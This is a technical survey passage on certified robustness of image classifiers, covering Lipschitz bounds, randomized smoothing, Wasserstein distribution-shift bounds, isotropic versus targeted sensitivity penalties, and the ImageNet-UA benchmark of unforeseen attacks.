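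A limit on L therefore guarantees that scores vary little from one noisy copy to another, but not that noise leaves the answer unchanged. A designer can test for that by running the network on noisy copies. If the average margin on those copies is 0.5, with L = 1 and σ = 0.1, then by concentration the chance of a changed answer is below 0.4%. But this test requires knowing the noise well enough to generate it, and the designer of an agnostic defence doesn't.

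The guarantee also weakens when the noise has a common cause. Suppose a flickering lamp shifts all 3,072 values by the same random amount, again with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each value varies exactly as before and the typical length is still about 5.5, but the whole disturbance lies along one line. A score with L = 1 can then have a standard deviation of up to 5.5 instead of 0.1. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives a formula for linear classifiers that covers both extremes. For noise with a total variance of 1, the advantage over the worst case is roughly

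‖w‖₂ / ‖√Σ w‖₂,

where w is the classifier's weight vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The ratio is √d when the noise spreads evenly over all directions, and 1 when it all lies along w.

Non-Gaussian noise requires a separate theorem. Vershynin gives a similar bound for independent noise spread uniformly over an interval. For other kinds of independent, bounded noise, his theorem also requires the score to be a convex function of the input, but the scores of deep networks generally aren't convex.

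### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also be a tool for limiting sensitivity. In randomized smoothing, the designer runs an existing network on many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the class that wins the most votes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the network chooses the top two classes under this noise. The winner cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

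(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this is another Lipschitz certificate. After the conversion by Φ⁻¹, each class's probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however sensitive the original network is. The designer chooses the noise to create this limit, and it need not resemble the disturbance that occurs in use. The certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, random or not.

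The main drawback is computation. The designer has to estimate p₁ and p₂ from a sample of votes, so the certificate holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. Delattre and colleagues note that the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n noisy copies, so halving it takes four times as many forward passes. Even if every vote agrees, the standard binomial bound at 99.9% confidence gives a radius of only 2.46σ from 1,000 passes and 3.81σ from 100,000.

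A less sensitive base network lets the designer certify a larger radius from the same number of passes. Delattre and colleagues average the network's class probabilities instead of counting votes, and a smaller L limits how much those probabilities vary between noisy copies, so the designer can subtract less for sampling error.

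## What does the same limit say when the whole data distribution shifts?

A certified radius applies to one input at a time, but a designer who ships a camera system to a foggier climate also needs to know the system's error rate over all the pictures it will take there. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast that rate can rise as the distribution of pictures moves away from the training data.

### The distance between two distributions

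The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose half the images in a collection move by 0.1 and the rest stay where they are. The average movement is 0.05, so the distance between the old and new collections is at most 0.05. It can be smaller, because another set of moves with a lower average may produce the same result. For example, if two images swap places, both move but the collection as a whole is unchanged, so the distance is zero.

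Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, write out the definition for an old distribution P and a new one Q:

W(P, Q) = the smallest average of ‖X − X′‖ over all ways of pairing points X from P with points X′ from Q.

Let g be any function of the input with Lipschitz constant K. Within each pair, g(X′) exceeds g(X) by at most K‖X − X′‖. Averaging over the cheapest pairing gives

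average of g under Q ≤ average of g under P + K · W(P, Q).

By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, W(P, Q) equals the largest difference in averages that any function with K = 1 can produce. So no smaller multiple of K would bound the difference for every g.

In classification, g is the loss, which depends on the label as well as the image. The simplest assumption is that an image keeps its label when it moves. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) builds this into the distance by making examples with different labels infinitely far apart. K then only has to limit how fast the loss changes with the image for a fixed label. In the four-pixel classifier, the weights of the difference between the two scores have an ℓ2 norm of 2. Cross-entropy loss changes no faster than that difference, so K = 2. A shift of distance 0.05 can therefore raise the average loss by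 at most 0.1.

### From loss to accuracy

Average loss is an unreliable guide to accuracy. Le and colleagues proved that a model that makes no errors under any allowed shift can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy loss than one that gets almost every input wrong under some allowed shift. For example, with two classes, a model that is barely right on every input has an average loss of about log 2, or 0.69, while a model that is barely wrong on 90% of inputs and confidently right on the rest averages about 0.62.

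The error rate has no finite Lipschitz constant, because an image's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between classes. The ramp loss replaces the jump with a slope. Let m be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so that a negative m means a wrong answer. For a chosen width γ, the ramp loss is 1 when m ≤ 0, falls in a straight line as m rises from 0 to γ, and is 0 from there on. A bound on the error rate follows in three steps:

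1. The value of m changes by at most √2 · L per unit of distance, by the argument behind the certified radius.
2. The ramp loss changes by at most 1/γ per unit of m, so its Lipschitz constant is at most √2 · L/γ.
3. The ramp loss is 1 for every wrong answer and never negative, so the error rate cannot exceed its average.

Together these give

error after the shift ≤ average ramp loss before it + (√2 · L/γ) · W.

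The four invented images used earlier to illustrate certified accuracy have m equal to 2.1, 0.3, 1.2 and −1.5, with L = 1. Their error rate is 25%. If they are equally common and the distribution shifts by 0.05, the bound depends on γ:

| γ | Average ramp loss before | Allowance for the shift | Bound on the error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
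| 2 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

A narrow ramp makes the allowance for the shift large, while a wide one counts correct answers with modest margins as partly wrong. The best width here is 0.3, the margin of the fragile image Ship B. An adversary with the same budget would do best to use it all on copies of Ship B, whose certified radius is 0.21. If the nearest wrong answer is exactly that far away, the budget is enough to flip 94% of the copies, raising the error rate by the same 0.24.

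The match reflects a general result. Le and colleagues report that Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2023) reduced the worst-case error rate to a budgeting problem of this kind, and also rewrote robust training for two-class linear classifiers as minimising a ramp loss plus a penalty.

The bound is useless for some ordinary shifts. Darkening every CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves the distribution by about 5.5. With L = 1, the allowance is then 7.8/γ, which exceeds 1 when γ is below 7.8. The constrained network that Brau and colleagues examined had a margin of only 0.34 on their example image.

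### When the bound on the loss is exact

Lipschitz regularisation adds a multiple of the loss's Lipschitz constant to the training objective. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst average loss over a Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions within a distance r of the training data. Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness*, showed that the two objectives coincide when the loss is a convex function of the input and changing a label costs enough:

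worst average loss within distance r = average loss + r · (Lipschitz constant of the loss).

The weight on the penalty is therefore the size of the shift that the designer wants to withstand.

A linear model with cross-entropy loss meets the convexity condition, but a deep network generally doesn't, so Cranko and colleagues treat its last layer separately. If the images shift by a distance r, the features entering that layer shift by at most r times the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers. The last layer's loss is convex in those features, so the formula applies there. For the whole network, the formula gives only an upper bound, whose penalty is r times the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers times that of the last layer's loss.

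*Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2021) examines the gap between the worst-case expected loss under a distribution shift and the Lipschitz-regularised loss, which bounds it from above. The upper bound requires little more than a finite Lipschitz constant. The gap is zero for convex losses. For other losses, the paper bounds the gap by comparing the loss with its convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds it.

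Even for a convex loss, the worst case can be a strange shift. Consider a data set made of identical copies of the four-pixel ship image, with an average movement of 0.05 in the most damaging direction:

| Share of copies that move | Distance each one moves | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.044 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.091 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.099 |

The rise approaches the limit of 0.1 only when a tiny share of the copies moves extremely far. The equality assumes that inputs can take any value, but a pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 1. With that restriction, the largest possible rise here is about 0.068, so even an "exact" penalty can overstate the possible rise for real images.

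### How a Wasserstein ball differs from an attack model

A Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution produced by moving each input a distance of at most ε, as well as distributions in which a few inputs move much farther. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), Bai, He and colleagues explain why this helps an adversary, who can move images near the boundary between classes slightly and use the remaining allowed movement on images farther away.

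The 2018 paper by Cranko and colleagues proves that the worst average loss under the norm ball cannot exceed that under the Wasserstein ball. In the 2021 paper, Cranko and colleagues show that an attack on individual inputs is as powerful as a shift within the Wasserstein ball when the attacker can give each input its own radius, as long as the radii average at most r. This result requires the loss to be continuous and the data distribution to occupy a bounded region without concentrating on single points.

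The difference in power is large in practice. Le and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 84.59% accuracy on clean images, measuring movement in the ℓ∞ norm and allowing a radius of 8/255 in three senses:

| What the radius limits | Lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|
| Largest movement of any image (the norm ball) | 55.54% |
| Root-mean-square movement | 25.19% |
| Average movement (the Wasserstein distance used here) | 12.89% |

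These figures come from attacks, so the true worst cases may be lower still. A Lipschitz bound on the average movement therefore covers much harsher shifts than the usual test. But it is pessimistic about disturbances such as light haze, which move all the images by similar amounts instead of moving the fragile ones most.

Certified accuracy for a norm ball also gives some protection against a shift of the whole distribution. If inputs move by 0.05 on average, at most 10% of them can move by 0.5 or more. In general,

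error after the shift ≤ 1 − (certified accuracy at ε) + W/ε.

For the four images with ε = 0.5, this gives 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is weaker than the ramp-loss bound. The inequality holds for any network with proven robustness at radius ε, whatever the training method, but it gives no guarantee for an adversarially trained network without such a proof.

### When labels do not travel with the inputs

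The bounds so far assume that a moved image keeps its label. Researchers more often assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking each input to its label stays the same. Confusing the two assumptions can invalidate a certificate.

Gokavarapu and colleagues state a certified bound for covariate shift, in which the average loss rises by at most the Wasserstein distance between the input distributions times the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the network. The theorem is false as stated. Its proof compares the losses at two different inputs as if both had the same label. A network that always outputs "ship" is a counterexample. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, so the bound allows no rise in the loss. But if 90% of the pictures show ships in training and 10% do in use, the network's error rate rises from 10% to 90%, although no picture's correct label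 has changed.

The bound does hold when each input keeps its label as it shifts, as in the paper's worked example. If label probabilities change by at most K′ per unit of distance between inputs, and the loss is between 0 and 1, adding K′ times the Wasserstein distance to the bound also restores the guarantee. But K′ is a property of the data, so no choice of network architecture can enforce this limit.

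A more general bound comes from Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Earlier theories compared the old and new labelling rules at the same input. If the training data contain no foggy pictures, however, they don't determine what the old rule would be for fog. Chen and Xia instead pair each old input with new ones by the cheapest transport, plus a small entropy term that makes the pairing unique. They then compare the labels within each pair:

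error after ≤ error before + (Lipschitz constants of network and loss) · (input shift) + (Lipschitz constant of the loss in the label) · (label difference across pairs).

"Error" here can be the average of any loss that changes at a limited rate with both the output and the label. In the counterexample, the optimal transport plan pairs a ship with a bird in 80% of cases. The label term is therefore 0.8, which equals the rise that the simpler bound left out. A stability constraint reduces only the input term.

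In one test, Chen and Xia trained a small network on 60 enzyme families to predict how well mutated enzymes withstand heat, and tested it on 120 others. Their estimated bound was generally just above the measured error. Differences in labels accounted for most of the failure, and a limit on the network's sensitivity would have done little to reduce that. On PACS, a set of pictures in different styles, the bound followed the trend in the error but was much looser. They measured the shift between styles in the features of a ResNet-50 network and used only the last layer's Lipschitz constant, because constants for whole networks of that size are hard to analyse. The bound therefore doesn't limit the effect of a given change in the raw pictures.

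*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) makes the same split for methods that return a set of answers meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate. A Lipschitz constant multiplies the shift in inputs, and a separate term accounts for a change in the labelling rule.

### What a designer can measure

The quantities in these bounds require different kinds of data:

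| Quantity | What a designer needs to find it |
|---|---|
| Upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant | The network's weights |
| Average ramp loss before the shift | Labelled data from the training setting |
| Distance between the input distributions | Unlabelled inputs from both settings |
| Label difference across pairs | Labelled data from both settings |
| Size of a shift that has not happened yet | No data can supply it |

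Unlabelled inputs are often easy to collect once a system is in use, but it is hard to estimate the distance between settings from them. In high dimensions, even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart, so the direct estimate is too large. Chen and Xia note that this bias shrinks only as N^(−1/d) for N samples in d dimensions. Halving it takes 2^d times as many samples, or about 10²¹ times as many in 70 dimensions. They reduce the bias by splitting each sample in half, measuring the distance between the halves, and subtracting this sampling effect from the measured distance between settings. They prove that the corrected estimate approaches the true distance, but only once the number of samples exceeds an unspecified threshold.

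*TRACE* (2026), a method for diagnosing such shifts, replaces the Wasserstein distance with a related quantity that is faster to compute, and the Lipschitz constant with a high quantile of the gradient sizes on held-out data. The result is a useful diagnostic but not a certificate, because the quantile leaves out the steepest gradients.

Even an accurate distance between inputs can also be too small for a bound that assumes images keep their labels, because it never exceeds the label-preserving distance and can be smaller. For example, if ships and birds exchanged appearances, a balanced collection of unlabelled pictures would look the same as before, so the measured distance would be zero while the label-preserving distance would not.

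### Choosing a radius in advance

DRO requires choosing r before training. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares DRO with ordinary training and with robust satisficing, which accepts a chosen amount of extra loss on the training data so that the loss grows more slowly with the shift. For ordinary training, the paper's bound on the loss in the new setting grows with the loss's Lipschitz constant times the full distance of the shift. The bound for DRO counts only the distance outside its ball, but adds a penalty that increases with r. The bound for robust satisficing multiplies the full distance by a smaller constant and adds a term for the extra loss accepted in training.

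A smaller upper bound on the loss does not necessarily mean a better model. In an example from Li and colleagues, the model has one parameter x between 0 and 1, its loss is |1 − xz|, and z is always 1 in training. Ordinary training gives x = 1. Across all distributions within distance r of the training distribution, the worst average loss is (1 − x) + r·x, which is the average training loss plus r times the Lipschitz constant. For any r below 1, this is also lowest at x = 1, so DRO gives the same model as ordinary training.

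Robust satisficing with an extra loss of 0.6 chooses x = 0.4. If z moves to 3, its loss is 0.2, compared with 2 for the other methods. If z stays at 1, its loss is 0.6 and theirs is zero.

Partial knowledge of the shift can help a designer choose between DRO and robust satisficing. The bounds favour DRO when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. They can favour robust satisficing when the designer knows the direction but has greatly underestimated the size. When the designer knows neither, Li and colleagues find no principled way to tune either method.

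A limit on the Lipschitz constant requires no r, because the resulting bound holds for every distance. A designer can start from a tolerable error rate and work out how large a shift the bound allows. For the four images, the error stays at or below 40% for any label-preserving shift of up to 0.032. The designer cannot learn from the network or its training data whether the next shift will be that small.

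## Why can an untargeted penalty be safer than one aimed at the wrong noise?

A designer may try to predict the direction of the next shift even without knowing its size. For example, a hospital laboratory may expect changes in staining and train its model to be less sensitive to those changes alone. If a different change occurs, the model may be as sensitive to it as before. An isotropic penalty requires no such prediction because it penalizes sensitivity equally in every input direction. Rajput's *The Matching Principle* compares the two approaches in a linear model that can be solved exactly.

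### The linear model

The model gives an input x the score w·x, and training without a penalty would produce the weights v. After deployment, a random displacement Δ moves each input but leaves its correct label unchanged. The second-moment matrix Σ, the average of ΔΔᵀ, measures how far inputs move in each direction. The average squared change in the score, called the drift, is wᵀΣw.

The designer doesn't know Σ and chooses another matrix, Σ′, to set the penalty on each direction. Training then minimises

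½‖w − v‖² + λ wᵀΣ′w,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹ v.

Along each eigenvector of Σ′ with eigenvalue μ, this formula divides the weight by 1 + 2λμ. An isotropic penalty has the same μ in every direction, while a matched penalty has a positive μ only in the directions where the noise occurs.

### The coverage theorem

If μ is zero in some direction, the divisor there stays at 1 however large λ becomes, so the weight never shrinks. Rajput's coverage theorem follows from this. If the penalty covers every direction in which the noise moves inputs, the drift tends to zero for every v as λ grows. If it misses any of them, then for some v the drift stays above a fixed positive value at every λ. Tests with a few kinds of noise can easily miss this, because the model may be insensitive to all of those and still sensitive to the one that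 occurs in use.

A penalty aimed slightly away from the noise can still remove almost all of the drift. Suppose the noise and all of the model's weight lie along one axis, and the penalty covers only a direction at an angle θ to it. The formula then gives a floor of sin⁴θ times the original drift, which is less than 0.1% of the original at 10°, 25% at 45° and 100% at 90°.

In the following example, v = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 2. The noise lies only along the first axis and has an average squared size of 1, so the drift is the square of the first weight. Each penalty divides a total of 1 between the axes.

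| Penalty | Share on each axis | Weights after training | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Matched | 1, 0 | 0.12, 0.8 | 0.0144 |
| Isotropic | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Wrong axis | 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Mostly the right axis | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.13, 0.57 | 0.017 |
| Mostly the wrong axis | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.43, 0.17 | 0.18 |

The isotropic penalty cuts the drift by 89% without using any knowledge of the noise. The wrong-axis penalty leaves the drift unchanged and removes most of the useful second weight.

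The mixed penalties are a compromise. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (2026) recommends flattening a model along the directions in which its inputs are expected to drift, "not everywhere at once", with a weaker penalty on the other directions as a safeguard. In the example, a 90:10 split does almost as well as the matched penalty if the expected directions are right, and still halves the drift if they are wrong.

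The isotropic penalty offers the best guarantee against an adversary who chooses the noise direction after seeing the penalty. The adversary would choose the direction with the smallest μ. If a budget B covers d directions, the smallest μ cannot exceed B/d, and only an equal split reaches that value. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) also describes isotropy as the best choice against an adversary, but its proposition concerns the direction in which a network is least sensitive, which an attacker would not choose.

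### What the isotropic penalty costs

The isotropic penalty also cuts the useful second weight from 0.8 to about 0.27. The drift doesn't measure this reduction, but the average squared error under noise does. Suppose the correct output is v·x and the clean inputs are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate. The error is then ‖w − v‖² plus the drift. At λ = 2, the error is 0.24 with the matched penalty, 0.36 with no penalty, 0.48 with the isotropic penalty and 0.77 with the wrong-axis penalty.

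A weaker isotropic penalty reduces the error to 0.26 at λ = 0.36, but above λ = 1.125 the error is higher than with no penalty. These values of λ depend on the size of the noise, which the designer may not know. The wrong-axis penalty increases the error at every λ.

The isotropic penalty in this model divides both weights by three, which doesn't change any of the answers from a classifier that uses only the sign of w·x. The ratio of the noisy weight to the useful one stays at 0.75, while the matched penalty lowers it to 0.15 and the wrong-axis penalty raises it to 3.75. For this classifier, the isotropic penalty is safer than the wrong-axis penalty only because it has no effect.

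Rajput notes that rescaling can change the drift without changing any prediction. The linear theory avoids this problem by holding the model's final stage fixed. The result also depends on the term ½‖w − v‖², which gives every direction equal weight. In most real problems, the training loss depends more on some directions than on others. An isotropic penalty then shrinks the least useful weights most, which can change a classifier's answers for better or worse.

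### How large is the constant?

Rajput writes that penalties covering every direction differ from a matched penalty "only by a constant". The drift falls in proportion to 1/λ² under both, so the ratio of the two drifts approaches a constant as λ grows. In the two-dimensional example, that constant is 4.

The paper doesn't calculate the constant for a large input, but it follows from the same formula. Suppose the noise occupies one direction among d, and both penalties have a total budget B. The matched penalty puts all of B on that direction and the isotropic penalty puts B/d on it. The isotropic drift exceeds the matched drift by a factor of

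((1 + 2λB) / (1 + 2λB/d))²,

which tends to d² as λ grows. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, d² is 9,437,184. At λ = 2 and B = 1 the factor is only about 25, but that is because the isotropic penalty has hardly any effect. It reduces the drift by 0.26%, while the matched penalty reduces it by 96%.

An isotropic penalty with a budget d times as large would reduce the drift as much as the matched penalty does, but it would also divide every useful weight by five. The isotropic penalty's disadvantage is smaller when the noise is less concentrated. If the noise spreads evenly over k of the d directions, the constant is (d/k)², which is 4 when k is half of d and 1 when the noise affects every direction equally. The case for an isotropic penalty is therefore strongest for broad disturbances, such as sensor noise, and weakest for a disturbance with one common cause, such as a change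 in lighting.

Rajput fitted a linear regression with 50 inputs and strong noise in five directions. The average squared error was 0.553 without a penalty, 0.529 with a wrong-axis penalty, 0.409 with an isotropic penalty and 0.101 with a matched one. The isotropic penalty reduced the error by about a third as much as the matched one.

### Experiments with deep networks

Rajput trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and added test noise in 16 known directions. The best-known result uses "hard projection", which freezes the chosen directions instead of penalising them. It needs knowledge of the true noise that a designer normally lacks. Other tests used a penalty during training, as a designer would. The table gives accuracy under noise or sensor disturbance, in per cent:

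| Test | Matched | Isotropic | Wrong directions | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, directions frozen | 75.8 | 65.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN), directions frozen | 74.1 | 35.8 | 26.6 | 24.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trained with a penalty | 64.6 | 61.6 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| Activity recognition from body sensors, trained with a penalty | 41.0 | 40.8 | 34.9 | 27.9 |

With frozen directions, the methods rank as the theorem predicts, although on SVHN the isotropic method recovers little of the lost accuracy. With an ordinary penalty on Fashion-MNIST, a penalty aimed at the wrong directions worked as well as an untargeted one. It cut the drift along the true noise directions to 19% of its original value, slightly lower than the 21% with the matched penalty. In the linear model, the wrong-direction penalty would have had no effect.

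Penalising one set of directions evidently made this network less sensitive in others too. The matched penalty produced less drift than the isotropic one only from about λ = 32, well above the usual setting of 2, and the wrong-direction penalty remained competitive up to λ = 128. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that a badly aimed penalty is dangerous at ordinary strengths. The activity-recognition test gives some evidence, because the wrong-direction penalty did worse than the isotropic one there, but the test's "matched" directions only roughly approximated the real sensor noise.

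Rajput also compared penalties with PGD training on CIFAR-10, using a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches:

| Training | Clean images | Gaussian noise | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 50.2 | 22.2 |
| Isotropic penalty | 78.4 | 73.6 | 20.3 |
| "Matched" penalty | 81.0 | 73.8 | 16.6 |
| PGD training | 64.7 | 62.2 | 44.6 |

The main text highlights the matched penalty, which beat PGD training by 16.3 points on clean images and 11.6 under noise but lost by 28 under attack. However, the appendix shows that the matched penalty was aimed at directions found by PGD, and the project's page *T7B — Adversarial / PGD perturbations* also labels it as non-isotropic. The isotropic penalty therefore gives a fairer comparison of untargeted and targeted training, and it shows the same trade-off.

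The penalty aimed at PGD directions cut the drift along those directions from 5.0 to 0.9, but accuracy under the PGD attack was no better than with ordinary training. Drift is an average, so reducing it doesn't guarantee protection in the worst case. PGD training, which acts as a sensitivity penalty in the directions its search finds, reduced the drift further, to 0.18.

The Gaussian noise in this test was hardly an unknown shift, because designers usually apply an isotropic penalty by comparing a network's internal features for a clean input with those for a copy with Gaussian noise added. Rajput's *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* reports a related CIFAR-10 experiment that included a control network, which processed the same noisy copies but had no penalty. A simple classifier trained on the control network's internal features reached 78.7% accuracy on clean images and kept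 93.7% of that accuracy under noise. The figures were 79.6% and 91.6% with the penalty, and 68.2% and 76.8% with ordinary training. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from training on noisy copies.

The same experiment shows why the overall size of the Jacobian is an incomplete measure of robustness. PGD training reduced this size from 34.6 to 3.0, while the isotropic penalty reduced it only to 8.1. But PGD training raised the ratio of the spread within classes to the distance between them from 1.09 to 1.35, so the classes were harder to tell apart. The isotropic penalty lowered this ratio to 0.90.

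### Where the penalty lost

*The Matching Principle* lists fifteen results in which a penalty improved on ordinary training, but only three used an isotropic penalty. The others used matched penalties, frozen directions or more complex schemes, and Rajput warns against counting all fifteen as independent successes for isotropy. Three of the fifteen come from Fashion-MNIST and two from the same CIFAR-10 networks, so a statistical test that treats them all as independent overstates the evidence.

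One of the isotropic results concerns common corruptions. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy under medium-strength corruptions rose from 82.9% to 87.2%, though the penalised network also trained for 20% longer. In another, the average error in predicting molecular properties fell from 52.1 to 41.5 when noise displaced the atoms. The third was a test on chest X-rays, where the isotropic penalty improved on ordinary training but lost to another method. It did worse than ordinary training on some other tasks:

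| Task and measure | Ordinary training | Isotropic penalty | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, accuracy under the worst shift (%) | 62.5 | 69.2 | 81.7 (virtual adversarial training) |
| Human pose with much of the image hidden, accuracy (%) | 34.0 | 28.0 | 33.5 (matched penalty) |
| Rare objects in street scenes, overlap with correct outlines (%) | 21.3 | 19.0 | 23.5 (multi-scale penalty) |
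| Office objects, web photos to camera photos, accuracy (%) | 22.4 | 18.4 | 26.8 (CORAL) |

Virtual adversarial training searches for the small perturbation that changes the network's output most, without using the label. It also had the highest accuracy on clean images in the X-ray test, 92.6% compared with 89.1% for the isotropic penalty. A control trained the same way but without the penalty reached 66.9% under the worst shift, so the penalty added only 2.3 points. The office-object figures come from the project's guide *When PMH helps (and when it does not)*. CORAL aligns the statistics of the two sets of photos, so it needs examples from the new setting.

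Rajput attributes the pose result to the kind of disturbance. Hiding part of an image removes information, whereas the theory assumes noise adds a displacement that doesn't depend on the image. But a designer who doesn't know what the disturbance will be can't check that assumption in advance.

Two other results raise doubts about the effect of aiming the penalty. In depth estimation with altered lighting and colour, the penalty aimed at the wrong directions had the lowest error, 0.211, compared with 0.215 for the matched penalty, 0.219 for the isotropic one and 0.242 for ordinary training. In speech recognition, the word error rate fell from 23.3% to 14.6% with a matched penalty, which is listed as one of the fifteen successes. But a second run of ordinary training on the same data reached 13.9%, so the penalty may not have caused the improvement.

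The coverage theorem applies only to the linear model. Rajput extends the isotropic result approximately to networks whose Jacobian hardly changes between inputs, but leaves the general case for deep networks open.

### When to trust an estimate of the noise

A designer with samples of the disturbance can estimate its directions and aim a penalty at them. *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?* (Rajput, 2026) proposes a test of whether the estimate is good enough. The trust ratio τ is the possible error in the estimate of Σ, divided by the gap between the eigenvalues of the chosen noise directions and those of the rest. If the gap is small, a modest sampling error can make a harmless direction look like a noisy one. When τ is below one half and the model's weights lie within the true noise directions, the extra drift from using estimated directions grows at most in proportion to τ². Rajput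 recommends aiming the penalty at the estimated directions when τ is small, spreading it evenly when τ is large, and blending the two in between.

In simulations with 32 inputs and two noise directions, Rajput scored each penalty by adding the share of the noise sensitivity that remained to the share of the useful signal that was lost. Lower scores are better:

| Penalty | Score with 80 samples | Score with 400 or 1,600 samples |
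|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.75–0.78 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Based on the whole estimated matrix | 0.28–0.43 | 0.30–0.44 |
| Chosen by the trust-ratio rule | 0.37–0.65 | 0.01–0.11 |

The isotropic penalty came last in every setting because it removed so much useful signal, and even a rough estimate from 80 samples was better than none.

A poor estimate of the noise can still do harm. On features from an activity-recognition network, removing the estimated noise directions reduced accuracy in all six settings, because those directions overlapped with the ones that distinguish activities. The trust-ratio rule did better than always removing them, but it beat leaving the features unchanged in only three of the six settings. The rule's fallback in this test was to leave the features unchanged, so the result supports caution about targeting estimated noise but doesn't show that an isotropic penalty helps.

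The trust ratio τ measures how precise a noise estimate is, but not whether the estimate matches the next disturbance. With thousands of samples of sensor noise, τ could be close to zero even if the next disturbance is fog. Rajput tested such a mismatch and found that the penalty aimed at the wrong noise failed, while the blended or isotropic fallback was safer.

### Directions that training never revealed

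In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) work out the best that any linear regression method could do against a shift in a new direction. The training data come from several environments, each of which shifts the inputs in certain directions. A hidden common cause may affect both inputs and outputs, so an ordinary regression can learn a misleading relationship. The true coefficients can be identified only along the directions in which the environments differ. Many sets of coefficients therefore fit the training data equally well, and each implies a different worst-case error, so the robust risk is only partially identified.

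For a model with coefficients β, the largest of those worst-case errors is

γ′(C + ‖Rᵀβ‖)² + error from shifts in known directions + error without a shift.

Here C is the largest possible size of the unknown part of the true coefficients, and Rᵀβ is the part of the model's coefficients that lies in the new directions. γ′ limits the average squared size of a shift along any of these directions. Suppose there is one new direction, with C = 1 and γ′ = 4. A model with a coefficient of 0.5 in that direction has a worst-case term of 4 × 1.5² = 9. Setting the coefficient to zero reduces the term to 4, the lowest value any model can achieve.

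In *The Matching Principle*, the correct label stays fixed as the input moves, so removing all sensitivity to the noise reduces the drift to zero. Kostin and colleagues instead allow the correct output to change with the input at an unknown rate, and an insensitive model misses that change. The best achievable error therefore grows in proportion to γ′ for any algorithm.

Once shifts in new directions are large enough, the optimal model ignores those directions completely. For smaller shifts, it uses them partly, because they may still help prediction. The penalty on β applies equally to all the new directions, about which the designer has no information, but not to directions that the training environments have revealed.

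Kostin and colleagues tested this approach on gene-activity data. For each of 28 genes, they predicted its activity from that of three others, using data from normal cells and from cells in which one of those three had been switched off. When the test data contained only the intervention seen in training, methods designed for the training shifts had the lowest error. When some of the test cells had a different gene switched off, those methods did worse than ordinary regression. The method that allows for shifts in unseen directions did better than both, and its advantage grew with the share of new interventions.

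## Does robustness to one attack carry over to other disturbances?

Training an image classifier against one attack usually gives it some protection against others. The protection is uneven, and training harder on the chosen attack can weaken this protection. Researchers measure this carry-over, or transfer, by training a model against one attack and testing it on disturbances not used in training.

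### A benchmark of unforeseen attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. They trained 48 models on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, each against one of eight attacks, and then tested the models with all eight. Three of the attacks are the usual ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ searches. The other five make changes that a norm ball describes poorly:

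- Elastic warps the image by moving its pixels short distances.
- JPEG alters the frequency values that the JPEG format stores, then converts the result back to pixels.
- Fog and Snow draw weather over the image.
- Gabor covers the image with a striped noise texture.

All five attacks search for the worst case. The Fog attack, for example, adjusts the parameters of a fog-drawing program until the model makes a mistake, whereas the fog in Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption test is random. Kang and colleagues found that light snow placed by a search caused more errors than heavy random snow.

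Raw accuracies under different attacks aren't comparable, because some attacks are stronger than others. Kang and colleagues therefore measured the best accuracy that training on each attack could achieve at six sizes of that attack, and scored every model against this standard:

score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies at those sizes).

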